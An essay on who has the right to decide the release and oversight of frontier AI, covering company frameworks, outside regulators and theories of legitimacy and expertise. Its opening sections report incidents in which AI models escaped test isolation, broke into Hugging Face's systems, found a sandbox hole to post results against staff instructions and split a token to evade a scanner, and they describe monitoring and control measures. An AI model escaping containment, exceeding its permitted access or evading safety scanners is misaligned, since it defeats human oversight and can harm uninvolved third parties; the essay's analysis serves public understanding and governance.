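# The legitimacy of expert and AI-assisted decisions about releasing and overseeing frontier AI

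## Who decides whether a frontier AI system is released

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the software around it. A small number of companies build such systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As of December 2026, the company that built a system usually decides whether it is safe enough to release. Government agencies test some models beforehand, and outside evaluators write reports on them, but few of these agencies and evaluators can block a release.

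A *release decision* makes a model available outside its developer, whether in full, in stages or to selected users. An *oversight decision* is any other decision that permits, restricts or stops a model's training, internal use or continued operation. For example, a company makes an oversight decision when it lets its own engineers work with an unreleased model, and a release decision when it sells that model to hospitals.

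Most of the evidence for both comes from *model evaluations*, which test a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. In one common test of hacking skill, the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers this test and some slower ones, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help or researchers compare how people do a task with and without the model. Other tests concern alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI combines fixed test sets, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits that stress-test the model's alignment.

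A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on such arguments. A test score is not enough, because someone still has to explain why the score is good enough for, say, letting the model write code unattended. In September 2026 OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the full safety case as an "aspirational north star", so at OpenAI it is still more a goal than a practice.

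In an *audit*, an outside party checks a developer's claims and practices using non-public information. An *expert panel* is a group chosen for its specialist knowledge to advise on a decision or make it. The panel can be inside or outside a company.

### From the end of training to general availability

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a detailed account of its procedure. It divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff, and release to outsiders. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from OpenAI.

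Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's top leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI at first keeps a newly trained model isolated from the internet and monitors everything it does, because it does not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). A central system called Control Room can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but the human response can take longer. On September 20, an agent working on a search task got out of isolation through a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began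 to look at it three minutes later, yet OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

The first decision is whether to allow internal use, in which staff use the model for ordinary work and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Beforehand, OpenAI tests whether the model gets round security limits, and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. The company also measures how easily a monitor can detect misconduct, for instance from the model's written reasoning. Employees judge all of this evidence. The Safety Advisory Group reviews some of these decisions, and the board committee has oversight of them.

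Capability tests then help determine whether the model can be developed further or released. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels. It doesn't release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. Critical models can still be released. EconoTimes lists GPT-6.2 Astra, which the public can use, as Critical for cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considers the original version of the framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

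OpenAI wrote a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. It covers risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and ranks models' abilities in three tiers. A model in the top tier for hacking can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Scalable tests give a first indication of a model's tier, and OpenAI also weighs attacks by human specialists, expert consultations and outside evaluations. It then makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" rather than assigning the tier automatically from a score.

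There are good reasons to leave room for judgement in interpreting test results. Better prompts or tools can bring out abilities that a test missed, so OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has at times treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. The AI Security Institute took a compatible view in its early days, when it thought the science was too young for an independent test to certify a system as safe. The people who interpret the tests therefore have a good deal of power.

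Their conclusions go into a risk report, which OpenAI calls a Safety and Security Model Report. The company also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform this justification. Outside experts contribute "as available and appropriate", so OpenAI decides when to ask them. OpenAI also decides how much risk is acceptable and whether the model meets that standard.

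In a limited preview, selected outsiders get the model before everyone else. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders and its Rosalind programme for the life sciences similarly give stronger capabilities to specialists who pass a vetting process. OpenAI runs both programmes, so it decides who gets access. The evidence at this stage concerns the users as much as the model, because the same ability can help a hospital or a criminal find vulnerabilities in the hospital's network.

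Before a general release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts that monitors raised during internal use. Outside parties test the most capable models. Leadership then decides, and the board committee can halt the release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit control, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it twice "formally requested a delay". The campaign counts this as limited evidence that oversight is working. That seems right, because court testimony is stronger evidence than a company's blog post, but requesting a delay is a weaker step than refusing a release. OpenAI has separately reported holding back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

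The last decision is whether to recall a model after release. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can shut off access or return to an older version. OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update its risk report on its most capable models, and for models under EU law it must look again if the grounds for accepting the risk have seriously weakened. These measures don't help much with an open model, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) anyone can download. Copies stay in circulation whatever the developer later decides, so the decision to release an open model is close to final.

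Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the companies name dangerous capabilities in advance, test for them, and tie safeguards to the results. In the 2025 versions, Anthropic gave the release decision to its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, while Google DeepMind gave it to internal governance bodies. Both companies wrote their own rules, apply them, and can revise them.

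### Why internal use needs its own decision

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is strong evidence that a model can do harm before it is released. During a cybersecurity test, one of the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, as 日本時事新聞 notes. Even a perfect process for reviewing releases would not have caught the problem, because no review of that model was due.

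A milder case shows how an internal decision can work. OpenAI built a model to work alone for very long periods and gave some staff access. During one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in, and then posted the results. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token into two fragments and rejoined them when using it.

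OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this kind of behaviour. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of checking one action at a time. When staff replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI takes this as support for starting small and watching closely. The case does support that approach, but OpenAI wanted to use the model and was also the one to decide that the repair was good enough.

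By the autumn, the debate had shifted to whether some models should ever be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources told Axios that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. An intermediate proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use and offer outsiders only products that use them.

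These sources are anonymous, and we have no count of them beyond "many". But they know things that almost nobody else does, and some fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. The companies did not dismiss the concern in their replies. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model for security reasons, and its spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

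Anthropic's point is a serious problem for the internal-only proposal. Holding a model back protects the public from users who would misuse it, but does little about a model that breaks out during a test or tampers with the code of its successors. It also reduces outside scrutiny, because many of the rules are triggered by release. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from circumventing oversight.

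### What outside bodies can do

The main American testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, when it was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI covering tests before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its independence is in some doubt because its officials have recently been reporting informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

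A June 2026 executive order created a second channel, through which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) stresses that the order expressly creates no licence or pre-clearance requirement. The White House finalised the details in August but had not published them when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the text, reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, defines neither term clearly, and would limit employees' access to a model during the review. But the review period is counted back from a planned release, so a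 model that a company intends to use only internally may never be reviewed.

Some American states have passed binding laws. California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk practices and requires them to disclose the evidence, while state bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way of gathering evidence for later policy, and notes similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. California's attorney general also sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments, and wants a court order requiring safeguards.

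The European Union has the strongest formal powers of the bodies described here. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that fails to comply. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for enforcing these rules. It does not require approval before release, so even in the EU the company makes the initial decision to release a model.

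Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within a company on agreed terms. In November, OpenAI named four organisations for this role: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They may publish their findings, subject to the disclosure rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Critics told NPR that the evaluators' access is too narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Companies that signed a voluntary White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026) are also due to hire auditors by December 31 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

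| Outside body | Power over a release as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Tests and advises by agreement; cannot delay or forbid |
| Federal agencies under the June order | Can review a model for up to 30 days if the developer volunteers it; cannot forbid |
| State of California | Can require disclosure and check claims; can ask a court to impose safeguards |
| EU AI Office | Can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall, with fines behind the request; does not approve models in advance |
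| UK AI Security Institute | Tests, advises and publishes; cannot delay or forbid |
| Embedded evaluators | Advise and publish on agreed terms; cannot delay or forbid |

The people who can release or withdraw a frontier AI system are often not the people who know most about its dangers. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its own safety advisers. A testing institute may understand a model's dangers well but have no power to block its release, while the European Commission can seek the withdrawal of a system it did not help build. The people who would bear the consequences of a mistake have no direct part in these decisions. The question of legitimacy is which of these groups has the right to decide, and why.

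## What it means for such a decision to be legitimate

A decision-maker has *normative legitimacy* when it has the right to decide, and *descriptive legitimacy* when the people affected believe that it has this right. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay on how the two are connected, starts from the questions of why people put up with power and whether they should. A decision-maker can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. People may think a company is entitled to release a dangerous model when it isn't, or refuse to recognise a regulator that has the right to stop the release.

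Legitimacy matters most when people disagree with a decision. Scharpf (2006), in *Problem Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, points out that a liberal government would fail or have to become a police state if people didn't comply with policies that they dislike and could easily evade. An order to withdraw a model depends on the same kind of compliance. A developer that only fears the fine will comply for as long as the regulator is watching. But if it accepts the regulator's *authority*, meaning its right to settle the question, it has a reason to comply even if its own engineers would have decided otherwise.

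The descriptive sense comes from the sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber held that a regime is legitimate if people have faith in it, whether because of tradition, the charisma of its rulers or trust in its legal rules. Beetham's *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) calls Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy were only belief, the powerful could produce it with a good publicity campaign, and poor public relations would explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989.

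Beetham's alternative is that power is legitimate when people's beliefs would justify it. This changes what a researcher has to look at. Beetham thought British elections were losing legitimacy because seats in parliament matched votes less and less. He thought this was happening before the public noticed, so an opinion poll would have missed it.

Beetham sets three conditions for legitimate power. Power must follow established rules, rulers and ruled must share beliefs that justify those rules, and the ruled must show consent through acts such as voting or signing a contract. OpenAI can easily meet the first condition when it releases a model under its own framework. Shared beliefs partly support such a release, since most people accept that a firm may sell what it makes, but it's much less clear that they accept a firm deciding how much risk of a mass-casualty attack the public should bear.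 Only users have agreed to anything, by accepting the terms of service, so the third condition is unmet for everyone else. Beetham's test also leaves open whether a society's beliefs are right, because it only measures power against them.

### Safety, legality, trust and popularity

Legitimacy is a property of whoever decides whether to release a model. It is separate from safety, which depends on the model and its safeguards and would be the same whoever approved the release and however they decided.

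Legality comes closer to legitimacy, and lawyers often treat the two as the same thing. But people can ask whether the law itself is justified, which is why Beetham counts legal validity as only the first condition of legitimacy. With frontier AI, the problem is more that the law leaves so much open than that it is bad. A company needs no approval before a release in the United States or the EU, so it can act lawfully without anyone having considered whether the company should be the one to decide.

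Trust, the expectation that someone will behave honestly and competently, is poor evidence of a right to decide because it is so often mistaken. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, use these cases to warn against relying on public belief. They think the danger is greater with automated systems because people tend to stop questioning an institution they deal with every day, computers look objective, and companies keep the details of these systems secret.

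A body can also be unpopular and legitimate. Voters regularly remove governments they consider fully entitled to govern, and Scharpf sees no serious legitimacy problem in that. The rise of parties that reject the whole system is the worrying sign. Similarly, users may be furious that a regulator has delayed a model they wanted and still accept that the regulator had the right to decide.

### Input, throughput and output legitimacy

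Political scientists who study the European Union distinguish three kinds of legitimacy. Scharpf separates *input legitimacy*, or government by the people, which depends on whether institutions respond to what people want, from *output legitimacy*, or government for the people, which depends on whether they generally solve people's common problems. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt added *throughput legitimacy*, which concerns what happens in the "black box" between input and output. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by whether policy-makers are accountable and whether the process is transparent, inclusive and open to civil society.

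Suppose a national agency has to decide whether a company may release a model with advanced skills in biology. The agency's input legitimacy depends on whether the people who would bear the risk had a say, through elections or otherwise, in the rule it applies. Its throughput legitimacy depends on whether it explains its decision, answers to someone for it, and listens to independent biologists and patient groups as well as the developer. Its output legitimacy depends on whether an agency set up this way tends to hold back dangerous models and let useful ones through.

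For Scharpf, output legitimacy comes from structures that reliably push decisions towards the common interest, such as courts, vetoes and independent central banks, rather than from satisfaction with a particular result. A company therefore gains no output legitimacy from releasing a risky model that happens to cause no harm.

OpenAI has built up some throughput legitimacy, with an advisory group, a board committee that has requested delays, and outside evaluators who may publish. It has almost no input legitimacy, since the public had no part in setting its standard of acceptable risk. Schmidt and Wood say that a good process can't replace participation or good results, although a bad process can discredit both. If an agency's reviewers turned out to own shares in the developer, for example, people would reasonably doubt the agency's safety findings and its claim to act for the voters. Scholars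 have been more willing to accept that good results can offset weak participation, but Scharpf denies that success in one can fully make up for failure in the other.

Input legitimacy doesn't require voters to elect the experts. Central banks and regulators make real policy choices, and Scharpf traces their independence to legislation that sets their purposes and that a later majority can repeal. An expert AI regulator could gain legitimacy the same way within one country. This is harder across borders, because majority rule only works for a group whose members have reason to accept being outvoted by one another. The people worldwide whom a release may affect are not obviously such a group.

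### What power is for, how it is used and who holds it

Philosophers have put similar distinctions in terms of power. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Even when well meant, such power is in tension with freedom, equality and a community's ability to govern itself. Lazar therefore asks what the power is used for, how it is used, and who holds it.

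For a release decision, the "what" question is whether the aim is good enough, for instance whether a model's medical benefits justify its dangers. The "how" question is about procedure, such as whether the company announced its rules in advance, applies them consistently and lets others challenge the result. The "who" question is what gives this company or agency the right to decide. Lazar reserves "legitimacy" for good procedure and calls the right to hold power "proper authority". Stone and Mittelstadt use "legitimacy" for that right, which is also what "normative legitimacy" means here.

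They complain that work on automated decisions mostly skips the "who" question. They studied writing about software that helps decide matters such as bail, loans and school places, and found that writers who discuss legitimacy tend to confuse it with public acceptance or with accuracy, fairness, expertise or efficiency. Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, for example, argue that automation undermines public agencies because officials don't understand their own systems and the systems make too many errors. This is a serious criticism of how the agencies use their power, but it suggests that an agency with an accurate system and well-trained staff would have nothing left to justify.

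Stone and Mittelstadt add that people who debate whether a system is fair can concede, without saying so, that its owner should be in charge of it. This happens in much of the debate about frontier AI. When outsiders argue over whether OpenAI's tests for hacking ability are hard enough, they are already treating OpenAI as the examiner. The complaint can go too far, though. Some of the writers they criticise say only that accuracy and fairness are necessary for legitimacy, and people can point out that a test is broken without first settling who should be in charge.

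Stone and Mittelstadt consider three possible sources of a right to decide, including consent and *public reason*. Consent works only if people know what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative, which limits it to low-stakes uses. Public reason, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, requires justifications that no reasonable person would reject. It suits basic constitutional questions, but reasonable people disagree about details such as acceptable levels of risk.

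Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Experts can still make the technical choices. For example, a legislature authorises insurers and sets their duties without setting individual premiums. In real democracies, citizens with more money and education have more influence, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

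### Three test cases

A few engineers at a cloud company might come to believe that a customer's model is about to help someone attack a power grid, and lock the model's weights without asking their managers or the police. Even if their aim is good and their belief turns out to be correct, they have no right to make that decision, because nobody authorised them to.

Some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, think that power is justified if it is used well. Joseph Raz has a subtler theory, in which authority depends on helping people do what they already have reason to do. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that being a far better investor than your impulsive friend doesn't entitle you to manage your friend's savings.

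The example shows that skill is not enough, but it is easier than the engineers' case because your friend's savings are your friend's own business, whereas an attack on a power grid concerns everybody. Stone and Mittelstadt also use a better comparison, the enforcement of laws against murder in apartheid South Africa. The regime was illegitimate, but it was still right for somebody to stop murderers. Likewise, the engineers may have been justified in acting, but that doesn't give them the right to decide next time, and they ought to hand the matter over as soon as they can.

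An authorised body's decision can be legitimate even if it is wrong. For example, a legislature might set up a licensing agency that hears evidence from all sides, publishes its reasons and approves a model, which criminals then use to shut down several hospitals. The approval was a mistake, but the agency had the right to decide. If a single error destroyed that right, no human institution could have it, and people who disagreed with a ruling could ignore it whenever they felt sure it was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on Rawls's view, institutions can be legitimate and still unjust.

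This protection has limits. An agency that exceeds its legal powers loses its claim to be obeyed in that instance. One that keeps making the same mistake has a problem with output legitimacy, because its structure evidently doesn't produce good decisions, and the legislature should change that structure. Victims may be owed compensation whether or not the decision was legitimate, because an agency's right to make a decision does little to determine who should pay for the harm it causes.

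Suppose the same agency now relies on an AI system that studies a model and returns "release" or "do not release". The system is always right, but nobody can work out how it reaches its answers. The agency has a good aim and has been properly set up, but Lazar would still consider its decisions deficient.

To show why, Lazar imagines a town that picks a hundred litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. One of them tells you to pick up some rubbish that you didn't drop. A real constable's order would give you a reason to obey, but you can't tell a real constable from an impostor, so it's doubtful that you have that reason. Lazar concludes that power must meet a *publicity requirement*, which means that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether those in power are following proper procedures and have a proper right to act. Lazar bases the duty to explain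 on this requirement.

The common argument that accuracy matters more than explanation is weaker for release decisions than for medicine. Most patients would take the more effective of two drugs even if no one knew how it worked. Lazar accepts the argument for medicine, where trials can verify the drug and doctors generally want what their patients want. Release decisions have much weaker checks, because no one can run a randomised trial of catastrophes and a developer's interests differ from the public's.

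This case is still less clear than the other two, because someone who thinks authorisation is enough could say that the agency has the right to decide but is using it badly. Lazar's requirement is also milder than it may sound. Citizens need to know which rules the agency applied, what evidence it used and who answers for the result, but they needn't understand a neural network. Where publishing the explanation would be dangerous, their representatives can hear it in private. An agency could meet much of this standard even with an opaque system, if it could show why it relies on the system and who may overrule it.

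### Why good performance may not win recognition

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that even a long record of good decisions won't stop people from questioning whether a company's decisions are legitimate. Abiri means descriptive legitimacy, so this is a claim about how people react. People judge power by who wrote its rules, whether they can follow the reasons and whether they can challenge the outcome. A perfectly benevolent AI could therefore work well and still face a crisis of legitimacy.

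Abiri's main evidence is social media. The platforms gave billions of people new ways to speak and organise, but the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules. Meta responded with its Oversight Board, a court-like body that publishes reasoned rulings on what may be posted. In Abiri's view, the board improved how Meta used its power but did not explain why Meta should have it. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) similarly argues that the written constitution Anthropic uses to train its models makes the company's principles visible, but that the company still asks everyone to trust it with political choices.

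The social media case is weaker evidence than it looks. Platforms also spread harassment and falsehoods, so people may have been objecting to bad performance. Most of them kept their accounts, too. Stone and Mittelstadt worry about the opposite outcome, that people will grow used to automated power and stop questioning it. Both outcomes may occur, with different systems or publics. So good performance doesn't guarantee recognition, but Abiri has not shown that it usually fails to bring recognition.

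Abiri recommends three principles for earning recognition:

- **Integration** means making the rules in institutions that people already regard as entitled to make them, such as legislatures, agencies or professional bodies with public duties. A public body would then set the risk threshold for a release, and the company's framework would carry it out.
- **Familiarity** means publishing rules and reasons in forms that people know how to use, with plain language and a record of changes. Abiri's test is whether ordinary people can find the rules and foresee the outcome. OpenAI's "holistic judgment" about a model's abilities would struggle to pass it.
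- **Contestation** means a real chance of a second look. Someone impartial reviews the decision by a fixed deadline, sees the relevant evidence and can order a remedy.

Contestation needs some adapting for frontier AI. A platform can restore a deleted post after an appeal, but nobody can recall an open model's weights once they are released, so the review would have to come before release. Abiri also warns that companies can go through these processes just for show, holding consultations that change nothing and letting reviewers see only what the company chooses.

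### Whether a company needs legitimacy to release its own product

All of this assumes that a release is an exercise of power over other people, which a company could deny. It could point out that a carmaker doesn't ask voters for a mandate before it launches a new car. The carmaker built the car, customers are free not to buy it, and the courts deal with defects. If frontier AI systems need special rules, the legislature can write them and companies will have to obey. Until then, on this view, an AI company needs no more legitimacy than any other seller.

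Stone and Mittelstadt concede much of this. They assume that powers the law already grants, such as an employer's power to hire and fire, need no new justification unless a new party gains power over people or the power itself changes. Their example is COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. When American courts began using it to help decide whom to detain before trial, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence that had belonged to the state. By this test, most chatbot updates create no new power that needs justifying. This fits Scharpf's view that the need for legitimation grows with the interests at stake.

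The best reply to the objection is that these decisions also affect people who are not customers. Lazar observes that users of digital platforms can't consent on behalf of other people who are harmed by what the users agree to. Lazar had in mind shared data that reveals things about third parties, but the point applies more strongly to physical harm and hacking. A criminal who has bought a model can use it to steal records from a hospital that is not a customer. Similarly, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the OpenAI test that ended in a break-in.

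That reply is too broad as stated. If imposing any risk without consent were illegitimate, hardly anyone could drive, build or manufacture. We let carmakers sell cars, for example, even though cars kill pedestrians who never agreed to the risk.

The carmaker's position is acceptable because the public, through its legislature, has decided roughly how much danger from cars it will tolerate. It has set safety standards, licensed drivers and required people to insure against the harm they cause. The carmaker needs no mandate of its own because it works within limits set by someone with the right to set them. Companies still set many of the limits on the most dangerous AI systems themselves. OpenAI, for instance, sets its own standard of acceptable risk even for mass-casualty incidents. Liability helps less with AI than with cars because a court can't make a company pay in full for a catastrophe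 that costs more than the company is worth.

The reply therefore supports the conclusion that when a model could do severe harm to outsiders, the company should not decide how much of that risk they must bear. It doesn't show that every release needs a vote or a licence. The company may well be the right party to judge whether its model stays within a limit that others have set, and the seller objection still applies to models that add little to the danger.

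The company can also answer that an elected American government considered the question and, with the June executive order, left the choice to the companies. This gives the company's decision some legitimacy, more than if the government had been silent. But such an order doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, and the American government doesn't represent people in other countries, who would be exposed to the same model.

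### Choosing who gets a dangerous model first

The objection that a company is just a seller is weakest when the company gives early access to a chosen few. Through its Glasswing programme, Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, before others could. There is an obvious case for giving defenders a head start, but Anthropic was deciding who could prepare for an attack first, not simply selling to whoever would pay.

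The argument against letting a private firm choose who gets access to its model is that any standard soon becomes political. If a company favours democracies, so that its model doesn't help anyone overthrow an elected government, it must decide which states are democratic enough, what to do about an ally that is becoming less so, and which side to supply when two governments claim the same country. A narrower standard, such as "credible defenders", has the same problem. An American company may think first of the firms whose software Americans use, while people in a smaller country would want their own government's cybersecurity agency on the list. Security engineers can judge how well an organisation protects its network, but that expertise gives them no standing to rank countries.

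The company need not release the model to everyone at once or withhold it from everyone. Either course could leave more people exposed, and a company that discovers a dangerous ability this week can't wait for a legislature to act. Like the engineers who locked the weights, it may be justified in deciding who gets access for now, even though it has no lasting right to do so. It can publish its criteria and let outsiders challenge them. The longer-term remedy is for a body that answers to the public to set the criteria, with the company's specialists checking which applicants can keep the model secure.

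## Whether knowing more gives a right to decide

The obvious reason for leaving release decisions to experts is that experts are more likely to get them right. A virologist can tell whether a model's instructions for growing a dangerous virus would work, and most voters and legislators can't. The argument from expertise turns this advantage into a right:

1. Questions about whether to release a frontier AI system have better and worse answers.
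2. Some people know these answers better than others do.
3. Those who know the answers better should decide.
4. Therefore, those people should decide whether to release the system.

Philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable *epistocracy*, an idea that goes back to Plato. *Estlund on Epistocracy* recounts that many democrats reply that political questions have no true answers, only personal preferences. That position is hard to hold about AI, because a policy that lets criminals shut down hospitals is worse than one that prevents this with only minor drawbacks, whatever anybody prefers.

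It is almost as hard to deny that some people know better. The philosopher David Estlund, the best-known recent critic of epistocracy, concedes this in *Democratic Authority* (2007). The claim doesn't require the knowledgeable to be infallible, or anyone to agree on who they are. It is also compatible with moral equality, because people can deserve equal respect and still differ in how well their education and experience have prepared them to judge.

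With a release decision, though, different people hold different parts of the relevant knowledge. A security engineer knows what a model can do to a hospital's network, and a hospital manager knows how long the wards could cope without that network. Deciding how much danger to accept for a medical benefit is partly a value judgement. So some people clearly know more about each part of the decision, but it is much less clear that anyone knows best about the whole.

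### From expert to boss

Estlund argues that knowing more does not in itself give someone the right to rule. He calls the mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even in medicine, where doctors make life-and-death decisions, a surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and the best surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses. By contrast, most of the people whom a dangerous model could harm have never consented to anyone's decision about it.

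Calling the step a fallacy shows only that the argument has a gap, which another premise might fill. Estlund therefore adds the *qualified acceptability requirement*, under which nobody may rule over others without a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Religion illustrates its appeal. Suppose one religion is true, so its believers know better than anyone else what the law should be. If knowledge gave authority, they would be entitled to rule over atheists, who don't believe that the believers have any special knowledge. Most of us think they wouldn't be, even though the atheists in this example are wrong.

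Estlund gives no weight to objections from people who think their own race should rule the others, or who only want power over other people. But a person can be badly mistaken and still qualified. Someone who thinks AI will never be dangerous would probably qualify, and so would someone who thinks it will kill everyone. Estlund deliberately leaves the boundary open, and Viehoff (2016) reports in *Authority and Expertise* that critics doubt there is a principled way to draw it. A company that dislikes a ruling also has a strong incentive to describe its objection as qualified.

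*Democratic Authority* argues that democracy does not fail the same test, even though many reasonable people doubt that majorities decide well. On this view, a voter who loses today may win tomorrow, whereas unequal political power puts some people under the formal and permanent rule of certain others. This extra subordination needs an extra justification, and without one the default is that nobody has such power.

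Estlund still thinks the quality of decisions matters. A coin toss gives everybody an equal chance, yet nobody would accept laws made that way. His model is a jury trial. We treat a verdict as binding even when it is wrong, because a trial does better than chance in a way that people on all sides can accept. One brilliant detective might identify the guilty more accurately, but people could dispute whether the detective is brilliant.

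This is a strong objection to a council of AI scientists that makes the final decisions on releases and picks its own successors. Such a council would permanently rank some adults' judgement above everybody else's on a question that affects everyone. The objection is much weaker against a panel that a legislature has set up and can abolish, because citizens keep their equal votes over whether the panel exists and what it may do. Estlund offers few institutional details, but the argument does not require voters to do the work of virologists.

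### Disagreement over who the experts are

Estlund expects people to dispute any list of experts, and AI is an example. People who fear a catastrophe would fill a panel with specialists in biological weapons and researchers who study whether models deceive their developers. People who care more about current harms, such as fraud or biased hiring software, would prefer fraud investigators, labour economists and civil rights lawyers. Sceptics who think both groups exaggerate might choose engineers who have installed AI in ordinary businesses and seen how it fails. Each group can accept that the others' candidates have expertise but deny that it is the kind that matters.

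More access to the evidence doesn't necessarily settle this, as the split among worried employees at Anthropic and OpenAI shows.

Track records can help people identify experts in some fields. Viehoff points out that you don't need to know how to make shoes to recognise a good shoemaker, because you can tell whether the shoes fit. People who disagree about medicine can also see that one doctor's patients recover more often than another's. But you can check someone's past moral judgements only against your own considered view, so people with different views will pick different moral experts.

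Release decisions involve some questions that testing can settle and others that it can't. To find out whether a model can break into a bank's computers, testers can run the attack and see who predicted the result. Estimates of the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe can't be checked this way. If a year passes without one, worried people can credit the safeguards or luck, while sceptics can say the risk was low all along. Someone who spent that year helping victims of AI-assisted fraud may think both groups were watching for the wrong harm.

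Estlund would say that these are qualified disagreements, and that no group can therefore impose its experts on the rest. Viehoff reaches a similar conclusion without requiring acceptability. If the point of obeying experts is to make up for our own unreliability, we must be able to tell who they are. Viehoff calls this the *identifiability condition*, and holds that people must usually be quite a bit better at recognising the expert than at answering the original question.

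That is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose a legislator would judge 70% of yes-or-no release questions correctly without help, and a real expert would judge 90% correctly. If false experts are always wrong, the legislator gains by deferring only if they pick the real expert more than 78% of the time. If false experts are right at least half the time, picking the real one more than 50% of the time is enough. So the legislator needs to be better at identifying real experts when false ones are dangerous, for instance because a company pays them to mislead, than when they are merely useless.

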